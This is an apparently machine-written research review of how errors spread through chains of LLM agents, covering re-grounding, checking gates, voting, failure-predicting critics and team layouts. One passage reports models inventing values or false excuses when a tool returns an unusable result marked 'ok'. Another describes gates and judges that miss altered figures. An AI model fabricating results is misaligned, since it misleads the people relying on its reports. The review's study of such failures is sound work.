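The re-derivability paper found that giving each stage the whole message history did not replace re-grounding. The history contained every earlier stage's output but not the original problem. Without an error, the history raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%. With the error in the first message, accuracy was 21.7%, almost the same as the strict chain's 20.8%. The history then contained the error and everything later stages had derived from it, but nothing to check it against. Adding the problem to the history raised accuracy to 60%.

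A message history may include the user's original request. The paper notes that AutoGen's group chats pass on the task as well as the messages, and that no widely used framework limits agents to the previous message by default. Some builders set up chains with this limit, as *The Hallucination Snowball* describes, but such chains are closer to a worst case than to standard practice.

The researchers also tried adding an inspector agent to correct the work. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed none of the Qwen models' results. One that could see it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 81.7%. That is close to the 83.3% the model achieved in a single call, so the inspector may simply have solved the problem again. In chains with no error, inspectors that couldn't see the problem lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19.2 points and Llama's by 13.3.

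### The Llama exception

Llama 3.1 8B has a retention of 0.957 in the re-grounded chain, so it looks almost unaffected by the error. But its strict chain solved only 20% of the problems even without an inserted error, compared with 51.7% for a single call. That left few right answers that the error could make wrong, and the fall from 20% to 13.3% is within the margin of error.

Llama was vulnerable to the error in a better chain. The researchers built a three-stage version, with one stage to understand the problem, one to solve it and one to give the answer. Llama solved 46.7% of the problems in this chain without the error, but its retention was only 0.232. It had appeared immune in the four-stage chain because that chain worked poorly. A chain that hardly works can therefore have high retention, so builders should also look at its accuracy with and without the error.

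### Why a single call often does better

In the same experiments, the strict four-stage chain with no inserted error scored lower than a single call by 26.7 points on Qwen3-14B, 12.5 on Qwen3-8B and 31.7 on Llama. The difference on Phi-4 was not significant. The three-stage chain roughly matched a single call on all four models, probably because its middle stage solved the whole problem and left less to lose at the handoffs. But that chain was no safer when the first message was wrong. In its strict version, Qwen3-14B's retention was only 0.137.

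*The Decomposition Tax* reports that, across 444 combinations of model, chain and test, re-grounded chains scored an average of 7 points lower than a single call and beat it in 127. The main four-stage chain scored an average of 12 points lower than a single call and beat it in 17 of 104 comparisons. The true gap may be larger, because some models ran out of tokens during the single call.

A model that solves a problem in a single call has the problem and all of its own working in context, so it never has to choose which facts a later stage will need. A chain splits the same work across several prompts, and each one adds a chance to drop or misread something. Re-grounding gives a later stage the original problem again, but not the reasoning that earlier stages left out of their messages.

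The same pattern appears with reasoning models. Tran and Kiela found that, at an equal reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% accuracy and sequential chains averaged 37.9%. A tenfold larger budget barely changed either figure. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only in a chain. In 23 of the 124, the chain's reasoning contained the right answer but its final output did not.

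Chains did better when the input itself was corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, a chain of Qwen3-30B agents beat a single agent. They suggest that working in steps helped filter out the misleading text.

Harder tasks can also reverse the result. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a single Qwen3-VL-8B agent beat multi-agent workflows by 48% to 40.5% on questions about long documents and by 38% to 33% on financial ones. On a dataset made harder on purpose, the workflows won by 39 points with the same amount of computation. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) used GPT-5.4 models and found an even larger advantage on a navigation puzzle, where the best single attempt succeeded 10% of the time and workflows averaged 89%. On a Sudoku puzzle, the single attempt did slightly better, 98% to 95%. An automated search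 had selected the workflows in this second paper, and they could make several model calls while the single attempt made only one, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation.

A chain is therefore most likely to be worth its losses when a single call can't do the job. One call can usually solve problems like those in GSM-Hard and MATH-500, so a builder should have another reason to split the work, such as tools or access rules that differ between stages.

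### When every agent keeps the evidence

Chains can also dampen a distortion when each agent has its own copy of the evidence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three agents judge whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese politicians in 2025. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent received the same background from Wikipedia and the politicians' Facebook pages, and each agent after the first also received the previous agent's stance and reasons.

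The researchers then showed the first agent ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. This imitated a manipulation campaign, but a judgment skewed by accident could spread in the same way. On a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (in favour), the comments moved the first agent's average stance by 0.171. The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, 54% smaller than at the first. When all three agents saw the comments, more of the shift survived.

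In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from the one it had reached from the evidence alone. The agent changed the inherited stance in 42% of those cases, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back towards its own reading. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring. Agents moved further when the disagreement was larger. They still copied the stance exactly in 53% of cases when it came from a different model and in 76% when it came from the same model.

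The first agent's slant evidently spread mostly through the written reasons that agents forwarded. Later agents shifted from their evidence-only views by an average of 0.097. The shift fell to 0.021 when agents forwarded only a stance and a confidence score, and to 0.067 when they forwarded only the reasons.

This result is more hopeful than those from the mathematics chains, but the study couldn't measure whether the agents became more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer on whether a politician should face recall. Hsu and colleagues also instructed each agent to treat the previous judgment as a reference and form its own view from the evidence. Most importantly, they never ran the chain without the official evidence. The agents' movement back towards their own readings suggests that the evidence caused the decline, but a chain without it would have tested this directly.

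### Would reasoning models avoid the loss?

The two papers by Bu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about source access, but they share the same four authors, test models with at most 24 billion parameters, and use mostly mathematical problems. *The Decomposition Tax* cites an earlier study that found a smaller loss. In that 2023 study, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a Claude model answer questions by breaking them into sub-questions. Average accuracy was 85.6% when the sub-questions shared one context and 81.8% when each had its own, although the second method also used more calls.

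The re-derivability paper switched off extended reasoning, which might help a stage notice and correct a bad input. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from their own errors two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but slightly less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. The models could see the question in those tests, so the results apply more to re-grounded chains than to strict ones. The best evidence for strict chains comes from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that gained 22.5 points when it could see the problem again.

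*OrchestraBench* (2026) inserted faults into an arithmetic chain run by a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always recovered. It never recovered when the fault put misleading material into its context, and the error reached every later stage. Re-derivability would predict this if the misleading material replaced numbers that the model could not reconstruct. Recovery from tool failures dropped to 70% when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan application.

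The closest test with current frontier models used games rather than mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In each world, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. A second version kept the same limit, but the note's writer could first read the full record of all earlier lives. The models included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning effort set to high.

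On the ten worlds where handoffs lowered its score most, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 out of 5 in the later lives of the ordinary chain and 3.47 when the writers could read the record. A single agent that remembered all its own lives scored 4.24. Access to the record therefore recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the ten worst worlds may inflate these percentages, but over all 56 worlds access still recovered 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss.

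In Liu's chain, it helped to show the source to the agent that writes the message. This is consistent with the finding that re-grounding belongs after the lossy handoff, because each writer had inherited a short note that lost most of the earlier observations. Asking the writers for a better note made little difference. In the mathematics chains, an instruction to keep relationships could work because the first stage had the whole problem. Liu's writers had only an old note and one life in the game to go on, so no instruction could make them record a rule that they had not seen enough of the game to discover.

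## Where in a chain can an error still be caught, and what do checks cost?

In the contract example, the best time to catch the wrong total is just after the reader agent reports it. A gate at that handoff can search the contract for "$2,400" and find no such amount. One stage later the message contains $2,160, and a search can't show whether that figure is right, because the correct amount, $3,780, isn't in the contract either. The gate would need the discount and would have to redo the calculation.

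*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop) studies this problem in a strict chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer turns the analysis into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Only the researcher has the filings.

In the paper's opening example, the researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year, and the writer blames the rise on supply-chain disruption. The reviewer approves the report because it doesn't contradict itself. The report now contains a growth rate and an explanation based on the false figure, and a simple search of the filings can't check either.

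### How detection changes along the chain

In the main experiment, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered 140 questions about real filings. The researchers altered 346 figures in the first agent's messages, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any source. A simple program compared the numbers with reference values, which included the correct answers and the first agent's message before the alteration.

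| Output checked | GPT-4o, no source | Program with reference values | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The researchers conclude that errors become harder to detect as they change form. But the detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a later agent had dropped from its text. In runs without checks in another experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents, 92% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's output, 66% in the writer's, and 61% in the final report.

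The first fall in GPT-4o's detection rate, from 72.0% to 60.4%, therefore probably means it got worse at detecting errors, since nearly all the figures were likely still present. The later falls may mostly be due to missing figures. If the first chain dropped figures at the same rate as the second, GPT-4o caught about 84% of those left in the final report, compared with 72.0% at the start.

The paper also reports that 23.7% of the errors survived to the end undetected. Neither checker found these 82 errors in the final report, but some may no longer have been there, so the percentage may overstate how many survived. Counting altered figures can understate the damage, because it misses any error that remains only as a wrong growth rate.

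### Stronger judges without the source

A better model might notice the errors without needing the filings. The researchers tested this by giving four more models the first agent's messages, where the errors are easiest to find:

| Model | All errors | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
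| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Llama 3 70B missed 49% of the errors, while Qwen3.5-397B missed 13%. Wrong percentages were easier to catch because a shift of several points often produces an implausible value, whereas a company's costs can be overstated by 15% and still look plausible.

The paper doesn't report how many correct figures the models flagged, and a judge that flagged every number would have a detection rate of 100%. The model with the highest rate may therefore have been better at recognizing errors, more likely to flag any figure, or both. The paper also projects, without measuring it, that Qwen3.5-397B would detect only 60% to 65% of errors in the final report. This assumes that its detection rate would fall as steeply as GPT-4o's, and part of that fall may come from figures that had disappeared by then.

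A company filing also contains many related numbers, which probably helps a judge spot one that doesn't fit. In the contract example, the judge sees only a total, with no related numbers to compare it with.

### One check at the end, or a gate at every handoff

The Gemini experiment compared three versions of the chain. The first had no checks. The second used a program to compare the final report with reference values. The third used the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs and passed notes with corrections to the next agent.

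| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The two kinds of check differ in more than timing, although the researchers describe this as a test of timing alone. The end check could flag an error but couldn't change the report, so it couldn't have lowered the survival rate. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must therefore be chance variation between runs. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back for correction.

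The difference between the first two versions' quality scores, 4.16 and 4.44, is also due to chance, because both versions produced their reports in the same way. The paper says the gates lower the score by 0.51 points, but this is measured from the higher of those two scores. Measured from the lower one, the drop is 0.23. The score also measures only whether a report is internally consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure can score higher than an accurate one with a gap in it.

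The reference values matter even more than the timing. Because the gates had them, only 1 of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value, and all three gates together added about 0.9 seconds. A deployed chain has no reference values, so its builder can use the filings instead, but each gate then has to find the right number in a long document and match it to the right claim, and it will make mistakes.

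Catching an error did not reliably remove it. The first gate caught 75.4% of the altered figures, yet 70.2% of them were still in the analyst's output, perhaps because the analyst mentioned both the wrong value and the correction. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's output and 16.2% in the final report. In 87 of the 266 cases that a gate caught, an agent removed the wrong value without adding the right one. A gate that replaced the number itself would avoid this problem.

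### What the survival formula predicts

The paper offers a formula for the share of errors that get through a series of gates. It multiplies the share that escapes each one. The first gate missed 24.6% of errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%, so the formula predicts a survival rate of

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

The measured rate was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding and to format changes that hid some values from the gates. A bigger problem is that multiplying the rates assumes a later gate is as likely to catch an error that an earlier gate missed as it is to catch any other error.

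Together, the three gates caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice what the formula predicts. The first gate missed about 85 of the 346 errors, and the other two together caught only about 5 of those. If the program can't match an altered figure at one handoff, for example because the figure is in different units, the same program will usually fail to match it at the next. Fewer than 23.1% of the errors survived because agents also drop figures without being prompted.

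The second and third gates may still have been useful, since they repeated corrections that an agent had ignored. The researchers never ran the chain with only the first gate, so the experiment can't show how much the later gates helped. Their advice to put the first gate where raw figures leave the source is sensible, but a second gate should be a different kind of check.

### A valid format says little about the content

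The check that requires the least work covers only the form of a message, such as whether it has every required field. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested what such a check misses. A chain running on GLM-5.2 processed 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. One stage made a decision, the next audited it, and the last tried to resolve any problems. Rahman gave the chain either intact evidence or one of three damaged versions.

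Adding up the three stages gives these results:

| Evidence | Outputs in a valid format | Outputs counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48% | 48% |
| Compressed, with details lost | 79% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 60% | 0% |
| Conflicting information added | 77% | 0% |

A check of format alone would have passed fewer than half of the outputs based on intact evidence, but 72% of those based on damaged evidence. A builder who looked only at this pass rate would conclude that the damage had improved the chain.

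An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model's verdict in it was positive. The zeros therefore mean that none of the 385 valid outputs based on damaged evidence contained a positive verdict, which may well have been the right response. A gate that checked the verdict as well as the format would have stopped all of them, but such a gate works only if the model detects that something is wrong.

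The audit stage flagged the damage in all 141 of its valid outputs, but the last stage did not resolve it in any of its 112 valid outputs. Rahman did not test whether letting the last stage fetch the missing evidence would have helped. The experiment was a single run with one model, and no outside judge assessed the answers. GLM-5.2 also often failed to follow the format even when the evidence was intact, which left plenty of room for the pass rate to rise.

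### The price of a false alarm

A gate that stops a good message can turn a success into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this harm for single agents working through a task. They trained a small model as a critic to predict, from an agent's steps so far, whether the agent would fail. The critic was very accurate on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

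The researchers tried both interventions, with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence. The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic, followed by the range across the four versions with it:

| Agent | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
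| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 26 points, the loss the paper highlights. Warnings cut it by up to 29 points, and it fell by more than 30 points on GAIA, although that test had only 30 tasks. The critic raised success rates only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

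The pattern follows from a short formula. Let f be the share of tasks that an agent fails without the critic, s the share of those failures that the critic saves, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

f × s − (1 − f) × d,

so the critic helps only if f is greater than d/(s + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of tasks, and the critic saved about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the critic should help. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 that the best version achieved in the pilot. The same trade-off decided whether removing suspicious messages paid off in the handoff experiments described earlier.

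A better critic would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points. Much of the harm came from the interruption itself. With Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 57% with no interruptions. It was 49% when interruptions came at random moments, as often as the critic made them, and 51% with the critic in the same test. Nearly all the damage occurred in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer often abandoned it after being interrupted.

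The critic's accuracy score may also be misleading. It came from 21 tasks, and a critic can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) makes the second point about coding agents and recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

Alarms can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts unpromising runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it used 15% to 20% fewer tokens.

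These critics interrupted an agent in the middle of its work and told it only that it might fail. A gate between two stages can avoid the interruption by running the first stage to completion twice and choosing the better output. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a perfect choice between two complete runs would add 7 to 11 points on HotpotQA, more than a perfect critic would, but a real gate still needs a way to choose. Some methods can't serve as gates because they need the next agent's answer first. The method in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* predicts errors slightly better than an earlier one (by about 0.05 in AUROC), partly by looking at how the receiver responded to a message. By then the receiver has already used the message, so the method is more useful for deciding which runs to repeat.

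### Voting on every step

The voting described earlier needs no source to check against. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to complete the longest error-free chain in this literature. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

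Each agent makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns its move and the new position, which go to the next agent. For every move, MAKER follows the same procedure:

1. Ask the model, GPT-4.1 mini, for an answer.
2. Discard the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. Otherwise, count it as one vote for that exact move and position.
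4. Repeat until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then pass it on.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly that of GPT-4.1 mini, a chain of a million single answers has practically no chance of being error-free. If each step instead accepts an answer only once it leads by two votes, the chance of an error-free chain rises to about 35%. A lead of three raises it to 99.9%, but requires at least three calls per step, or more than three million in total. Each extra vote makes an error at a given step about 1,000 times less likely, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps.

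For this kind of task, the result is evidence against the claim that errors inevitably build up in long chains. GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even in 2025, and Meyerson and colleagues chose it over some stronger, slightly more accurate models because it was cheaper. But the puzzle has several features that most work lacks.

First, although each later agent depends on the previous one's account of the position, as in a strict chain, that account contains everything the agent needs. Re-grounding would therefore add nothing, unlike in the mathematics chains. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. In a preliminary test, other agents worked out how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

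The steps are also small enough for answers to match exactly. If each agent had to make 500 moves, with a 1% chance of error on each, fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely correct, and collecting three correct answers would take about 450 attempts. Two correct paragraphs rarely match word for word, so a vote on a written report needs another model to decide which versions mean the same thing, and that model can be wrong too.

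Voting depends most on errors differing from one attempt to the next. In a test on 10,000 positions, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never made a mistake on the same position. In the full puzzle, however, one move needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one. The right answer won because it was still the most common.

If the same wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one in only 23% of cases. Requiring a lead of six lowers that to 8%, so more voting makes the chain worse. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's random redundancy from a check that gives a definite verdict. In the contract example, a vote among several reader agents would correct an occasional swap of digits, but if a smudge makes "$4,200"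 look like "$2,400", they will all agree on the wrong total.

Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers, where other systems try to repair the format, reduced this danger by lowering the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, usually because the model had become confused and was arguing in circles. Badly formatted answers often came from the same confusion. A format check can therefore help when a new answer is easy to generate, even though a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

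### Do some team layouts contain errors better?

A builder can also put the checking into the layout of the team, by having one agent coordinate the others and review their work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four layouts with a single agent on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper gives each layout an error-amplification factor:

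| Layout | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent: agents work alone and software joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised: agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator plus some direct discussion | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Centralised: a coordinator reviews the others' work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

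The 17.2 can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already fails 53% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also proves that if agents make independent errors on separate parts of a task, the team's failure rate is at most the single agent's rate multiplied by the number of agents. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents.

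The amplification factor estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues found that the failure rate itself rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give an even lower range, from 1.18 for independent agents to 0.98 for debating agents, which did slightly better than a single agent. When the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor on its own did not significantly predict success.

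A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. A single agent left out information it needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for a centralised team. Numerical errors fell much less, from 21–24% to 18%. On average, centralised teams solved no more tasks than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns, but results varied widely by task. Centralised teams solved 63% of financial analysis tasks, which divide easily into parallel parts, compared with 35% for a single agent. The closest of the six tasks to a chain was a planning task in which every step depends on the one before. There, centralised teams solved 28%, compared with 57% for a single agent.

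A central agent, or hub, can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a contagion model to the spread of errors among agents. Errors spread faster through teams that communicated via a hub than through decentralised ones. Every message passes through the hub, so a wrong figure it accepts soon reaches the whole team.

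## Does a stronger model make up for contaminated inputs?

A stronger model can affect a chain in four ways. It makes fewer new errors, so later stages receive fewer contaminated inputs. It knows more, so it may notice an implausible input. It may recover better after an error. It also follows instructions more closely, which does harm when an instruction or an input is wrong.

In the contract example, a better discount agent that uses the wrong total will subtract the 10% more reliably, but its answer will still be wrong. It might instead flag $2,400 as suspiciously low, and might correct the error if it could open the contract.

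Upgrading a model has all these effects at once, and few experiments separate them. There is very good evidence that stronger models make fewer new errors. Their ability to recover from an upstream error varies much more and depends mainly on whether they can still get the right value.

### Fewer errors to pass on

By the product rule, a chain whose steps are each correct with probability p can run for ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps before its chance of being free of errors drops to 50%. That is 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate and 693 if each is 99.9% accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. A single-step test would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points between these two accuracies, even though the chain can run ten times as long.

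The experiment to test this idea used a task with very easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The model has all the facts and the full procedure, so a failure can't come from missing knowledge or poor planning.

The researchers ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of extra size showed no sign of shrinking.

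Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Another test measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540.

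If an experiment measures only final accuracy, a model that makes fewer new errors can also appear to be better at recovering from errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* measured the two separately on MathVista and MMMU, tests that include questions about images. Ordinary models made logical errors in 53% to 55% of cases and reasoning models in 32% to 45%, but both kinds recovered from their errors about equally often. A more accurate upstream model also sends fewer wrong messages that could override a later stage's correct answer.

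### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used the running total to test directly whether old errors cause new ones, which the repeated document edits in DELEGATE-52 could not show. They replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones in the same format, chose how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even after a fully correct history, the length of the conversation caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

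Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as more of the earlier answers in it were wrong, and larger models solved only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But they still did worse as more of their earlier answers were wrong, and according to one of the paper's captions, this effect grows with model size.

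The researchers call the effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which may be why size doesn't help.

Reasoning did help. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to get answers right, whereas ordinary training rewards a likely continuation. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so less of the past can influence the model.

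Hiding all but the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning in Gemma 3 12B. This is one advantage of a chain of separate agents, such as MAKER, because each agent starts with a short message instead of a long history.

However, the experiment measures new mistakes, not the repair of old ones. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 500, the altered history gives 300, and the next word is worth 20. By the paper's definition, 320 is correct, and a model that recalculated from the words and got 520 would apparently get no credit. The test therefore shows that reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones in these models, but it can't show whether reasoning would have corrected the old ones.

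When asked for a check at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but their longer answers filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy barely changed, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Reasoning can also spread errors of its own. *FoE* (2026) found that large reasoning models often reuse a wrong intermediate result in their reasoning text. Correcting a later error usually did not prevent new ones if the original mistake remained, and many apparent corrections changed the wording but kept the wrong value.

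As of early December 2026, there was no known direct replication of the injection experiment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) is the closest follow-up. It used Qwen3 models of the same sizes but an easier task, in which the model only adds one to a counter. The models kept the counter accurate, whereas they had failed to keep an accurate running total in the injection experiment, probably because each step of counting is simpler.

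It is also unclear how common self-conditioning is in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They found it in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, but caution that correct steps are hard to identify in such tasks.

### Noticing a wrong value

Knowledge helps a model spot some errors, such as the altered figures from company filings. But agents respond much more reliably to an error message than to a wrong value that arrives in the normal way.

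Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, added one fault per run to tools that agents used for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. Some faults were explicit errors, and others were plausible wrong values, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a fault, so 58.8% overstates how well they recognised wrong values.

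The six models formed three pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same family: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their partners but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they recovered. Another language model judged what each agent had noticed by reading what the agent wrote next, so doubts in a model's private reasoning may not have counted.

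Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast in 1,024 cases where a tool returned nothing usable. The models never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but they did so in as many as 45.3% of cases when it marked an unusable result "ok". A contaminated message in a chain is usually like the result marked "ok", because the upstream agent has finished its job and has no error to report.

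### Recovery depends on having the right value

*OrchestraBench* provides the most direct comparison of weaker and stronger models on the same faults. Besides the main experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers ran the arithmetic chain on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, with 30 runs for each fault. The table shows how often each model still reached the right final answer:

| Fault | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
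|---|---|---|---|
| A tool reports a failure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 20% | 33% | 10% |
| Misleading material enters the context | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' results conflict | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three models, recovered from 3 of the 90 hidden faults in the last three rows, and the other two recovered from none, so capability seems at first to make almost no difference.

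The researchers acknowledge that part of this follows from the design. The model still has the numbers when a tool fails, but it loses the original number when a fault replaces it with a wrong one. As in the tool-calling test described earlier, the scoring accepts only the original correct answer, which no model can reach without that number. Retrying did not help either, because the fault was still present on the second attempt.

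A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct upstream value and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the hidden and ambiguous faults. When they allowed corrections but withheld the value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with no correction. Almost all of the improvement came from having the value rather than from any ability to detect the fault.

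*OrchestraBench* used a single model for all the stages, with the faults written into its prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that capability can't replace missing information, but they can't show how well the three models would use a source if they could consult one.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested that case. They gave agents questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, and altered the first relevant result that a tool returned. The table itself stayed correct, and the agent could look at it again. This table compares two models in three agent frameworks:

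| Kind of error | Framework | GPT-5.4-mini, unaltered → altered | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or ranking | LangGraph | 100% → 32% | 100% → 68% |
| Wrong number or ranking | smolagents | 97% → 62% | 97% → 85% |
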